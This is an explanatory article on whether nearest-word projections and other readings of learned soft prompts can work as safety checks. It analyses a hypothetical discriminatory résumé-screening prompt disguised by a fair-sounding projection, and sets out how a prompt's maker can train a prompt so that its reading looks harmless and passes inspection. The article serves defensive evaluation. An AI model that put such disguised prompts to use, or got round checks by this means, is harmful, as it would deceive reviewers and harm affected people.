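# Can a learned continuous prompt be read well enough to serve as a safety check?

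## What a learned prompt is, and what a check on one would have to show

A learned prompt is a list of vectors that goes before a language model's input and does the job of a typed instruction. A developer finds the vectors by training, while the model's weights stay fixed. The same model can sort news stories by topic with one learned prompt and score chatbot replies for rudeness with another. Researchers also call a learned prompt a soft prompt or continuous prompt, to distinguish it from the "hard" prompts that people write in words. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced the usual training method and named it prompt tuning.

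The vectors occupy the places where the vectors for words would normally go, so people may try to translate them back into words. A translation would be useful because anyone who downloads or buys a learned prompt receives an array of decimals, from which nobody can tell whether the prompt makes a model polite, careless or prejudiced. A reading is any text that someone offers as an account of what the prompt makes the model do. It might settle the matter before the prompt is used, but it might also reassure people who ought to be worried.

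### From text to vectors, and from examples to a prompt

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers, in a table that holds one vector per vocabulary entry. All embeddings in a given model have the same length, d, so a text of n tokens becomes an array with n rows and d columns.

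The array then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per position, mixes in information from other positions, and outputs a new vector per position, called a hidden state. The embedding of "bank" is the same in every sentence, but its hidden state a few layers up is different after "river" than after "savings". The model uses the hidden state at the end of the stack to compute the probability of each vocabulary entry being the next token. The embedding table and the matrices inside the layers are the model's weights, which ordinary fine-tuning changes. A model is frozen when the developer keeps its weights fixed.

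Prompt tuning starts from a frozen model and a set of worked examples, each an input x with its correct output y. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, write the prompt as an L-by-d array P, that is, L vectors of d numbers each. Stacked on top of the embedded input X, it gives the model L + n rows to process. Training looks for the P that makes this quantity as small as possible:

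ℓ(P) = average over the examples (x, y) of loss( M([P; X]), y )

Here M is the frozen model, [P; X] is the arrays P and X stacked, and the loss is a penalty for wrong outputs, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39.

A developer fills P with starting values, either random numbers or copies of the embeddings of ordinary words, and runs a batch of examples through the model. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each number in P changed slightly. The developer then adjusts only the numbers in P, moving each slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Lester and colleagues repeated this cycle for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples at a time.

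The training loss depends only on the model's outputs, so training does not favour vectors near the embeddings of sensible words. A typed prompt can use only rows of the embedding table, whereas the vectors of a learned prompt can lie anywhere in the embedding space. There is also no single correct prompt to decode, because training runs that start from different random values end in different prompts, as Khashabi and colleagues point out.

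Learned prompts are small compared with the models they steer. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) train prompts of 20 vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a whole prompt has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers, roughly one for every 98,000 weights. Prompts this small can still perform well. Lester and colleagues tested learned prompts on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The prompts did worse than full fine-tuning on the smaller versions of Google's T5 model but matched it on the 11-billion-weight version, where even a single vector gave strong results.

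### At the input, at every layer, or in the vocabulary

Prompt tuning inserts trained vectors only at the input, and the frozen layers then process them. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) puts trained vectors in front of the text at every layer. A layer moves information between positions by computing two vectors at each position, a key and a value. The layer compares later positions with the keys and passes them the values in proportion to the match. Software stores the keys and values of earlier text in a cache so that the model need not recompute them for every new token. Prefix tuning fills the first few slots of that cache, at every layer, with numbers learned in training rather than computed from text.

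Li and Liang train vectors at every layer because these are more expressive than vectors at the input alone and can affect the upper layers directly. Vectors at the input are already strictly more expressive than typed words, since they need not match any word's embedding. Li and Liang's prefix for turning data tables into sentences had about 250,000 numbers, and they describe such prefixes as "free parameters which do not correspond to real tokens".

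A reader can at least compare an input vector with the word vectors in the embedding table. No such table exists for the keys and values in the middle of the model, because the model computes them from context, and the same word produces different ones in different sentences. A method that looks up the closest word therefore doesn't work on them.

The smallest kind of learned prompt is a single new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add one word to a model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding, leaving the rest of the model frozen. The word then appears in ordinary English requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer". One of their words stands for single-sentence replies. Without it, Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT averaged 42.9 sentences per answer on their questions, while the training examples averaged 1.2.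 Using the word closed 98% of that gap. A user can also ask the model for synonyms of the new word, since it fits in a sentence like any other, but Hewitt and colleagues warn that the answer may be hallucinated or unrelated to the word's effect.

### Where people use them now

Learned prompts are five years old and now have several kinds of use, most of them still in research. The tools are easy to get. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, the guide to a standard open-source library for adapting models, includes prompt tuning and prefix tuning. It also says that soft prompts "aren't human readable", because the vectors aren't matched to the embeddings of real words.

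Companies increasingly have one language model grade another's output, and using learned prompts to train these graders bears directly on safety. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) do this in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, using 9,615 turns of shop-assistant chatbot conversation that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. They trained 32 vectors for each of these qualities on each of four models, two sizes each of Qwen and Llama. In all twelve combinations, the vectors brought the model's ratings closer to the human ones than a short written rubric alone did.

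Janusko and colleagues then removed the rubric, leaving only the vectors. The 9-billion-weight Qwen model's scores agreed with human ratings slightly better than before on all three qualities, but the experiment also changed how the score was obtained from the model, so the small gain may have another cause. The 8-billion-weight Llama model's agreement on toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. No sentence in the Qwen grader states what counts as toxic, so a person who wants to know has only the vectors and the ratings to examine. Janusko and colleagues say that their experiments cannot show how much of the prompt concerns the meaning of the task, how much the use of the scale, and how much the habits of the annotators.

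Learned prompts have also been used beyond text. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple adapt a frozen vision-language model to aerial, industrial and medical images with ten labelled images per domain. One to three vectors, placed between the image and the question, matched the average accuracy of the best of several adapters with up to hundreds of millions of trainable numbers. These were single runs, and scores varied by 20 to 28% between random starts. The researchers also put learned vectors into a robot-control model. The vectors helped a great deal on two tasks that the robot had barely managed, but on a third, which it could already do, they overrode the competent behaviour. This unintended effect is a small example of a prompt doing something other than what it was trained to do.

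A more ordinary use is to make chatbots less likely to invent facts. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) describes training several prompts offline for this purpose, using a grader model to pick the best one, and placing it before every user's question. The training needs access to a model's embedding layer, so the method works with open-weight models.

The largest learned objects in this family replace documents in the model's context. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a cache of keys and values so that a frozen model answers questions as if it had been given a document, such as a company's annual filing. The model first generates questions about the document and answers them, and training then adjusts the cache until the model's answers match those it gives with the full text present. They call the process "essentially equivalent to prefix tuning", and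 on their benchmarks the caches performed as well as the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), at Amazon, extend this to one cache per document and to collections of more than a million tokens. Their test sets include fictional patient records and corporate earnings reports.

Separately trained caches can interfere with each other, although Eyuboglu and colleagues had reported that they could be combined without retraining. Hardalov and colleagues trained 20 patient caches separately, and each worked well alone, with 73.6% of questions answered correctly. When all 20 were loaded together, accuracy fell to 26.0% on five-option questions, where guessing would score about 20%. Training the caches together fixed this. The effect of a set of trained vectors therefore depends partly on what else is in the context, and a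 correct account of one cache by itself could still fail to predict how the model behaves in use. Research on how these caches work internally has barely begun, and *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) describes its own contribution as a preliminary investigation.

### A résumé screener with a harmless description

Khashabi and colleagues illustrate how a reading could mislead by imagining a company that sells a learned prompt for ranking résumés by qualifications and merit. The prompt also discriminates against applicants from a minority group, perhaps because the designer intended it or because the training data was biased. To reassure customers, the company shows them the prompt's projection, a reading that replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. The projection describes fair ranking reasonably well. Customers try the prompt on a few résumés, none of them from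 the affected group, and see nothing wrong.

This is a thought experiment. Khashabi and colleagues experimented with ordinary text classification and did not train a discriminatory prompt. But their experiments do support the step that sounds least likely, because they produced wayward prompts, which perform one task well while their projections spell out unrelated or contradictory text.

The customers' own tests are also likely to miss unfair treatment. Suppose the prompt mistreats one applicant in a hundred and a customer tries 50 résumés at random. The chance that none of the 50 is affected is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%. If an affected applicant does turn up, the customer sees only a low score. To recognise it as unfair, the customer would have to run the same résumé again with the relevant detail changed, and so would already need to suspect that detail. A reading of the prompt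 is appealing because it might tell the customer which detail to suspect.

### Faithful and plausible

The harmless description in the scenario is plausible because it is fluent and fits both what the customers expected and most of what the prompt does. But it is not faithful to what the prompt causes, because it leaves out the one effect that the customers would have refused to pay for.

People are good at judging whether a reading of a learned prompt is plausible, but they have almost no direct way to tell whether it is faithful. A reviewer who reads "rank the applicants by merit" can see at once that it is a sensible instruction for a résumé screener, but cannot tell from the text whether these 81,920 numbers have the same effect as that instruction. A jumble such as "rank skill surname lower degree" would look like noise to most reviewers but might be the more faithful reading.

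Lester and colleagues write that an ideally interpretable prompt would consist of natural language that clearly describes the task, explicitly asks the model for some result, and makes it easy to understand why the prompt produced the behaviour. A reviewer can check the first two conditions by reading the prompt, but checking the third requires running the model, because it concerns what caused the behaviour. Kongsomjit and colleagues similarly distinguish descriptions that are merely "plausible-sounding" from ones that are informative about the task. Like Hewitt and colleagues, they test for this difference by giving the model the description in place of the learned vectors and measuring how much of the behaviour returns.

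Faithfulness also comes in degrees, which matters more for safety than for most other purposes. A reading that captures the main task but omits the exceptions is enough for a researcher who wants to know a prompt's general purpose. It would fail as a safety check in the résumé case, where the exception is the problem.

### What a reading would have to do

There is a reasonable argument for using readings as a safety check. The model's weights are the same with and without the prompt, so any change in behaviour comes from adding one small array. If a method can turn that array into text, a reviewer can examine the text in a minute. Unlike a test, the text might also describe what the prompt does on inputs that nobody thought to try. A company could therefore improve safety by rejecting prompts with alarming readings and admitting the others.

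The conclusion needs four premises, and each one is a requirement on the reading method.

1. When a prompt steers the model toward harm, its reading usually shows this.
2. When a prompt is harmless, its reading seldom looks harmful.
3. The reading also shows effects that are rare, or that appear only under some condition.
4. The reading still shows the harm when the prompt's maker has chosen what the reading will be.

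Detection and false alarms are rates, which a researcher can measure by taking a collection of prompts, some known to be harmful, and counting how many the method flags in each group. Coverage of rare effects and robustness to a hostile maker determine whether those rates apply to prompts outside the collection. If every harmful prompt in the collection makes the model rude in every reply, a method could flag all of them and still miss a prompt that makes the model rude only to people who mention a disability. The model's replies under that prompt would nearly all be unobjectionable, and a summary of the prompt would naturally say so.

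Robustness fails for a different reason, which is that a maker who expects an inspection can train the prompt to pass it. The maker can add a term to the loss that rewards a harmless reading, and needs only a copy of the reading method or a good guess at it. Laboratory prompts come from researchers who had no stake in how the readings turned out, so any link between the vectors and the text is a by-product of ordinary training. Measurements on such prompts, however many, cannot rule out deliberate evasion.

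If a company tests a prompt less because the check didn't flag it, its safety depends on the check meeting all four requirements. The résumé supplier was offering its customers a clean reading as a reason to test less. The requirements seem too strict for a check used only to pick out prompts for closer testing. Hardly any safety measure in any field meets all four, and people use smoke detectors that miss some fires. When a flag only leads to more testing, false alarms just take up some staff time, and a method that catches half of the careless mistakes is worth having.

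### An invented example with a thousand prompts

An example with made-up figures shows how much the requirements matter. A platform hosts 1,000 learned prompts, of which 20 are harmful. Its reading method flags 80% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones.

It flags 16 of the 20 harmful prompts and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, 65 in all. So only 16 of 65 flags are right, about one in four, even though the method wrongly flags just one harmless prompt in twenty. The general formula, with r for the share of prompts that are harmful, s for the rate of detection and f for the rate of false alarms, is

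share of flags that are right = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

and the term (1 − r)f dominates whenever harm is rare. If only 2 prompts in 1,000 were harmful, about 3% of flags would be right. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% in the original example would raise the share from 25% to 62%.

Of the 935 unflagged prompts, 4 are harmful. That is 0.4%, compared with 2% before any check, so a customer who picks an unflagged prompt at random runs about a fifth of the original risk.

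If the makers of harmful prompts could always choose the readings their prompts receive, the method itself would be unchanged and would still treat harmless prompts exactly as before.

| | Makers ignore the reading | Harmful makers choose the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 49 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| Flags that are right | 16 of 65 (25%) | 0 of 49 |
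| Harmful prompts among the unflagged | 4 of 935 (0.4%) | 20 of 951 (2.1%) |

All 49 prompts the check now flags are harmless, so removing them leaves a collection with a very slightly higher share of harmful prompts than before. Any method that flags harmful prompts less often than harmless ones has the same effect, to a lesser degree.

Most of the benefit is lost even if only some makers are this careful. If 10 of the 20 harmful prompts come from people who make sure their prompts read as harmless, and the method catches 8 of the other 10, then 12 of the 943 unflagged prompts are harmful, or 1.3%. That is three times the risk a customer would calculate from the advertised detection rate of 80%, and the customer cannot tell from the readings which of the two figures applies.

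## Replacing each vector with the nearest word

Projection, the reading that the imaginary résumé company showed its customers, is the simplest kind. It turns a prompt of 20 vectors into a string of 20 tokens, and anyone who has the prompt and the model's embedding table can compute it without running the model at all. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, define the lookup for each vector this way:

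projection of p = the token y for which D( e(y), p ) is smallest

Here p is one vector of the prompt, e(y) is the embedding of token y, and D is an unspecified measure of distance. The choice of D can change which token is nearest.

### Three measures of nearness

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, so it is large when two vectors point the same way and also when they are long. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, so it depends only on direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

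Suppose a model's embeddings have just two numbers each, its vocabulary has three words, and the prompt vector is (2, 1).

| Word | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | (0.8, 0.4) | **1.00** | 1.34 | 2 |
| brief | (2, 2) | 0.95 | **1.00** | 6 |
| rude | (1, 6) | 0.59 | 5.10 | **8** |

The nearest word by cosine similarity is "kind", whose embedding points in exactly the same direction as the prompt vector but is only 40% as long. The nearest by Euclidean distance is "brief". The dot product is highest for "rude", mostly because that embedding is so long. A reviewer would draw a different conclusion about the same prompt from each measure.

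The disagreement comes from the lengths of the word vectors, as this identity shows:

(distance between p and e)² = |p|² + |e|² − 2(p · e)

If every e had the same length, Euclidean distance, dot product and cosine would all pick the same word. The Euclidean result also depends on the length of the prompt vector. Multiplying it by ten, to (20, 10), changes the nearest word from "brief" to "rude", because the dot-product term then outweighs the differences in |e|². Training can lengthen a vector in this way.

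### Words that fit the task

Lester and colleagues tried projection on their own prompts in 2021, and their results still make up much of the evidence for it. For each vector, they listed the five nearest tokens by cosine similarity, and these were usually related. One vector's neighbours were all forms of "technology", and another's were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the embedding space had no such clusters around them, so Lester and colleagues suggested that the prompts were learning "word-like" representations.

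Some of the words also fitted the task. In prompts for classification, the nearest neighbours often included the class labels, which are the words the model must answer with. Prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions of which about 20% concern nature or science, often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" as nearest neighbours. Lester and colleagues suggest that a prompt may work partly by preparing the model for a subject area, though they call for more investigation. If so, a safety reviewer could learn something true and useful about the training data from the projection alone.

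They were less hopeful about reading the words in order, writing that the prompts "show little interpretability" as sequences. In prompts of 100 vectors, several vectors often had the same neighbours. The prompt may have had more room than it needed, or the model may have had trouble keeping a piece of information at one position. Either way, the reader gets only a set of hints, without the grammar needed to tell whether the prompt favours "science" or avoids it.

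### Words left over from the start of training

By default, Lester and colleagues started some vectors as copies of the class labels' embeddings and the rest as copies of the embeddings of tokens sampled from the 5,000 most common in the vocabulary. After training, the labels were often still among the neighbours of the vectors that had started as their copies. So if "positive" and "negative" appear in a projection, they may be there because the developer put them in before training.

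The same doubt applies to the clusters. The neighbours of the untrained embedding of "technology" presumably include "technologies" and "technological", and a vector that started there and moved only a little would keep them. Comparing the trained prompt with random vectors doesn't rule this out, but comparing it with its own starting values would. The science words would also be better evidence if they were reported with counts of such words for the starting values and for prompts trained on other question sets.

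The objection does not apply to one result. Lester and colleagues also trained prompts from random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the class labels still turned up, typically near several vectors at once. These labels must have come from training, so projection did recover something the prompt had learned. But the discovery is modest, because the labels are the words the prompt makes the model produce, and anyone could find them by running it once. In the résumé case, they might be "suitable" and "unsuitable", with no indication of the grounds for either.

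### Reading a vector as a mixture of words

Perhaps a single word is too little for each vector. Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, read each vector as a weighted sum of many word embeddings:

p ≈ r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … + rᵥeᵥ

The weights r can't be negative, and the reading consists of the words with the largest weights.

Some mixture always fits at least as well as the nearest word, since the nearest word with a weight of 1 is itself a mixture. If weights could be negative, there would usually be infinitely many exact fits, most of them meaningless, because BERT-base, the small 2018 model that Ju and colleagues used, has 30,522 tokens but only 768 numbers per embedding. The method therefore needs a way to choose among mixtures. Ju and colleagues restricted the vocabulary to the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's data. They also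 added a loss term that gives a word more weight if replacing the prompt with it produces model outputs similar to those under the learned prompt.

They trained three-vector prompts on 100 labelled examples per class to classify film-review sentences (SST-2), longer film reviews (IMDB), Amazon product reviews and news stories (AGNews). Then they ran a plug-in test, giving the model each reading in place of the learned prompt. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

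| Task | Learned prompt | Nearest word | Weighted mixture | Random prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.4 | 49.9 | 75.2 | 49.9 |
| IMDB | 71.5 | 50.1 | 66.8 | 51.8 |
| Amazon | 78.1 | 50.1 | 69.7 | 50.4 |
| AGNews | 86.5 | 49.6 | 74.2 | 39.7 |

On the three review tasks, the nearest words did no better than guessing, which gives 50%. On news stories, they recovered about a fifth of the learned prompt's advantage over a random one. The mixtures recovered between 70% and 89% of that advantage.

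However, the mixtures were hardly any closer to the learned vectors than the nearest words were. Their average squared distance on SST-2 was 0.0025, against 0.0026 for the nearest words, and on the other tasks they were about 10% closer. Most of the improvement seems to come from the term based on the model's outputs, and accuracy on BERT-base rose as Ju and colleagues gave that term more weight. This counts against plain projection's assumption that the token with the nearest embedding also has the most similar effect.

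A person also cannot read a mixture of up to 1,500 words, so Ju and colleagues kept only the top five words for each vector and retrained the weights on labelled data. On SST-2 this scored 74.8%, against 54.0% for the five nearest words and 57.1% for five random words. Across all four tasks and three training set sizes, the nearest words beat random ones in eight of twelve comparisons. Because the weights were retrained, these scores measure what someone could build from the words, which is a more generous test than what the words convey to a reader.

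The mixtures did lead to one discovery. For SST-2, the nearest tokens included "the", "his" and "of", while the mixtures' top words included "taste", "quality" and "something". Ju and colleagues suspected that the prompt was making the model respond to praise or blame of anything, not just the film. They added an irrelevant sentence of the opposite sentiment to each review, such as "The food tastes delicious" after a negative one. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 52.3%. With a prompt trained on the full data set, it fell from 86.9% to 2.5%, so the model was nearly always following the added sentence.

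This is the most useful application of a word-level reading in these experiments. The reading suggested a fault, and a test of behaviour then confirmed it. It is less clear how much the reading helped, because all three sentences that Ju and colleagues tried contained words from it. They did not test an irrelevant sentence without those words, and such a sentence might have fooled the model just as well.

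They also applied the method to prompts made of ordinary words, where the right answer was known. It gave "What" 41% of the weight in one prompt but gave "exactly" less than 1%, with more weight going to synonyms such as "completely". "Cat" got 1.3%, in the middle of a jumble of words, because it had no bearing on film reviews. Plain projection by Euclidean distance would have recovered all of these words, since the vectors were their embeddings. The "cat" result is awkward for a safety check, because a word that has no effect on the data at hand may still matter on other inputs.

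### Far from every word, or right beside one

The evidence so far comes from older models. The main objection to projection comes from a 2023 workshop paper by Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*. They found that learned prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those of natural language, and concluded that comparing them directly with words may mislead. Patel and colleagues add that the nearest tokens are gibberish and that replacing the prompt with them loses all of its benefit. They conjecture that word embeddings are so sparse that the nearest one is usually far away, and that a model may behave erratically between these embeddings because its original training included no other points. They did not test the two explanations separately.

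The nearest words can be unrelated to what a prompt does. The self-published article *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a prompt of four vectors, trained to have the same effect on Google's Gemma 3 4B as the instruction "Be concise." The prompt closed 97% of the gap between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction. The tokens closest to its vectors were "London", a Bengali word meaning "of individuals", a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate" and a Korean word for "became", all with a cosine similarity of around 0.09.

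That is roughly what chance would produce. Embeddings in Gemma 3 4B have 2,560 numbers, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√2,560, or ±0.02. The vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, and the largest of that many random similarities would be about 0.09. Real embeddings don't point in random directions, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that "London" means anything here. Projection always returns a token, however poor the match, and a reviewer who sees only the string can't tell a close match from an accidental one.

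Results from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, suggest that reporting the similarity and ignoring weak matches wouldn't be enough. They take a model that reinforcement learning has improved at, say, mathematics, and train a prompt of 256 vectors to give the earlier version the same skill. Each vector starts as the embedding of a randomly sampled token. When they projected the finished prompts for six models, between 84% and 100% of the vectors in each still had their starting token as the nearest word.

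In five of the six models the vectors had nevertheless moved a long way, with a median cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.34 to the token they started from. The starting token can still be the nearest because in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly all directions are close to perpendicular. If training adds a displacement three times as long as the original vector and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity to the starting token drops to 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32. An unrelated token will usually score even lower, so the lookup returns the starting token even though most of the vector is new.

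In the sixth model, GPT-OSS, training barely changed the vectors' direction. Their cosine similarity to the starting tokens was 0.999, an angle of less than three degrees, which is an excellent match by any threshold. Yet in the GPT-OSS prompt for mathematics, the random starting vectors closed 2% of the gap in next-token probabilities between the earlier model and the improved one, while the trained vectors closed 86.8%. The two prompts therefore have nearly the same projection, even though one does almost nothing and the other does most of what its developers wanted. The trained prompt worked mainly by making the model question and check its intermediate results, and a list of randomly sampled tokens doesn't show that.

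So distance from the vocabulary, which Bailey and colleagues point to, can't fully explain why projection fails. Projection also fails when the vectors are very close to words, because the lookup discards the small differences that change the behaviour. These results make the doubt about Lester and colleagues' class labels look more serious, since in all six models most of the projected words were the same as before training.

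There may be no short text that does much better. Zhang and colleagues wrote two instructions telling the model to check its work, and the better one closed 2.1% of the gap. They tried only two wordings for one prompt, so someone might still find a text that works.

### One vector, one word

Looking for the nearest word assumes that each vector stands for a word. Prompt tuning doesn't ensure this unless the developer uses a training method that forces the vectors to be words. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, object to projecting prompt vectors one at a time, and there is good reason to think a prompt's effect is often spread over many vectors.

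If a prompt's vectors started as "the", "of" and "table", and training added the same small displacement to all three, that displacement would produce the entire effect of training. Projection would discard it and return "the of table". Something like this may happen in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that the changes to their 256 vectors lay in fewer independent directions than random changes would, with an effective number between 44 and 157. They caution that this describes how the vectors moved and not what the movement does, but it suggests that much of what training added is shared across the vectors.

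Theory supports the same conclusion. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov et al., 2023) shows that a learned prompt can't change the relative attention a layer gives to different parts of the input. It can only push the layer's output in a fixed direction. All the vectors in the prompt can contribute to that push, and there is no reason for each vector's contribution to correspond to a word.

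Some of a learned prompt's effect may not depend on any content that could be read. *From Noise to Diversity* put random vectors, drawn to match the overall mean and variance of the embedding table, in front of mathematics problems. In several settings they raised accuracy about as much as trained prompts did. The paper proposes that unfamiliar vectors make the model's first few words less predictable, so repeated attempts explore more lines of reasoning. Projection returns a word for any vector, including these random ones.

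### Projection as a check on ordinary prompts

None of these experiments projected a set of prompts that included harmful ones, so there is no measured detection rate, even for undisguised prompts, which should be the easiest to detect. The available evidence suggests the rate would be low. If the projection of a prompt for concise answers begins with "London", there is little reason to expect the projection of a prompt for rude answers to contain anything rude.

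No one has measured the rate of false alarms either, and they look hard to avoid. The harmless prompt for concise answers had "to intimidate" among its closest tokens. A developer who starts from randomly sampled words will sometimes sample an alarming one, and it will probably still appear in the projection after training. A reviewer could discount such words by comparing the projection with the starting values, but someone who downloads a prompt often won't have those values.

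Projection is even less able to reveal rare effects. The best example of a topic showing up in a projection is science in BoolQ, where it accounted for a fifth of the questions. A résumé screener that mistreats one applicant in a hundred leaves far less for projection to detect, and Ju and colleagues designed their mixtures to favour words that matter on the data at hand.

On this evidence, projection meets none of the first three requirements. On robustness, Khashabi and colleagues have shown that a prompt's maker can choose its projection in advance. Projection can still be worth doing because it takes almost no compute and an odd word may suggest an input to try, as "taste" did for the film reviews. But a projection with no odd words doesn't justify trying fewer inputs.

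## Prompts that perform one task and read as another

A developer can train a prompt to do one job well and, within limits, choose the text it projects to. Khashabi and colleagues trained some prompts that sort film reviews by sentiment but project to an instruction for a different task or to a line of code. Their experiments show that a developer can make a projection misleading on purpose, but don't show how often projections mislead when nobody intends it.

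### The hypothesis and the training method

Khashabi and colleagues state their hypothesis for any model, any task and any prompt length L. Let p* be the best learned prompt of that length. Then there is a small number Δ such that every text t of L tokens has a prompt p with

|ℓ(p) − ℓ(p*)| < Δ and projection of p = t

Here ℓ is the average loss on held-out test examples. So p does the task nearly as well as the best prompt, and its projection is t. The texts include irrelevant sentences and instructions that contradict the task.

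The claim is informative only if Δ is small. There are finitely many texts of L tokens, so if each has at least one prompt that projects to it, a large enough Δ will cover them all, even if some of those prompts are useless for the task. Only experiments can show how small Δ can be, and Khashabi and colleagues expect it to vary with the model, the task and the length of the prompt.

To find wayward prompts, they added a term to the usual training loss:

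ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ × dist(p, t)

The distance is the squared Euclidean distance between each vector and the embedding of its target token, averaged over the prompt. When γ is zero, this is ordinary prompt tuning. A very large γ would hold the prompt to the target text and ruin its accuracy. Khashabi and colleagues mostly used 0.01. If every vector is a distance of 2 from its target, the extra term is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. The task loss would rise by the same amount if the model's probability for the right answer fell from 0.90 to about 0.865. Training therefore moves the vectors that far only if doing so lowers the task loss by at least 0.04.

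The experiments used GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks. Two tasks grade the sentiment of film reviews, on a scale of two grades (SST-2) or five (SST-5). The others sort news stories by topic (AGNews), sentences into subjective and objective (Subj), and questions by the type of answer they need (TREC). The 62 target texts were unrelated to these tasks. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large text collection.

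Each prompt started as the exact embeddings of its target text and trained for 2,000 steps. Three random seeds per combination gave 62 × 5 × 3 = 930 wayward prompts. For comparison, Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts of the same length from the same starting text without the distance term. One round of training and testing took about six minutes on a single A100 processor.

### Accuracy and overlap

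The figures are averages over all target texts and seeds. The drop in accuracy is relative, so a fall from 50 to 49 counts as 2%.

| Task | Accuracy without the distance term | Accuracy with it | Relative drop | Word overlap with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
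| TREC | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

The overlap is an F1 score, which penalises missing and extra words but ignores punctuation and articles. One wrong word in a 14-word sentence gives about 93%, so a typical projection here has at most one or two mistakes. On TREC, about one word in seven is wrong. Khashabi and colleagues suggest this may be because effective prompts for TREC are hard to learn.

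On average, the prompts fall short of the exact match the hypothesis requires, but some individual prompts achieve it. One prompt sorts news stories with 89.2% accuracy, yet projects word for word to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts.

The mistakes in imperfect projections sometimes reveal the prompt's real task. One target for SST-5 ended with "passive sheep", which became "terrible sheep" in one projection, and "terrible" is one of the five answers the prompt must choose between. That prompt's accuracy was 53.6%, against 51.2% for the prompt with the exact projection. In a prompt for news topics, the word "Category" appeared in the middle of the unrelated instruction. A careful reviewer might notice such words, but the prompt's maker can see them too and could train again with a larger γ or another seed until they disappear.

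Very short prompts are harder to disguise. On AGNews, Khashabi and colleagues tried target texts of 4, 7, 14, 28 and 56 tokens. With four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60%, probably because so short a prompt has too little room to do the task while staying close to the target text. With 14 or more, the overlap was near 100% and accuracy dropped only slightly.

On SST-2, making a prompt read as a different task reduced accuracy less in larger models. The relative drop was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, 0.5 to 0.7% for the two middle sizes, and 0.2% for the largest, with 1.5 billion.

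### Reading as the right task is no better

Khashabi and colleagues also wrote true descriptions of the five tasks and trained prompts to project to those. These prompts lost 1.6% in accuracy on average, compared with 1.4% for prompts that projected to irrelevant texts, so being near a correct description didn't help on average. The results varied a good deal by task. On Subj, the loss was 4.1% with the true description and 1.5% with the irrelevant texts, while on TREC it was 0.5% with the true description and 2.3% with the irrelevant texts.

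They take this as further evidence that "continuous prompts don't relate to the task being solved", which is too strong. The control compares only prompts that a developer has forced to stay near a chosen text. It shows that there are no better prompts near a true description of the task than near a random sentence, but not where prompts end up without that constraint. Still, if the prompt's maker may have chosen the text it projects to, a projection that describes the task correctly is no evidence that the prompt does only that task.

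The control is also worth repeating on a newer model. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so a correct description of a task gives it little help. A model that does follow instructions might have better prompts near the true description.

### Many vectors share one nearest word

Khashabi and colleagues explain waywardness in two steps. The first is that projection maps infinitely many vectors to each word (their Proposition 1).

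Take a word with embedding c, and let r be the distance from c to the nearest other embedding. Let x be any vector closer to c than r/2. For the embedding c′ of any other word, the triangle inequality gives

distance(x, c′) ≥ distance(c, c′) − distance(c, x) > r − r/2 = r/2 > distance(x, c)

So x is closer to c than to any other word and reads as that word, as does every vector in the ball of radius r/2 around c. A prompt has one such ball for each position, and each vector can move anywhere inside its ball without changing any word of the projection.

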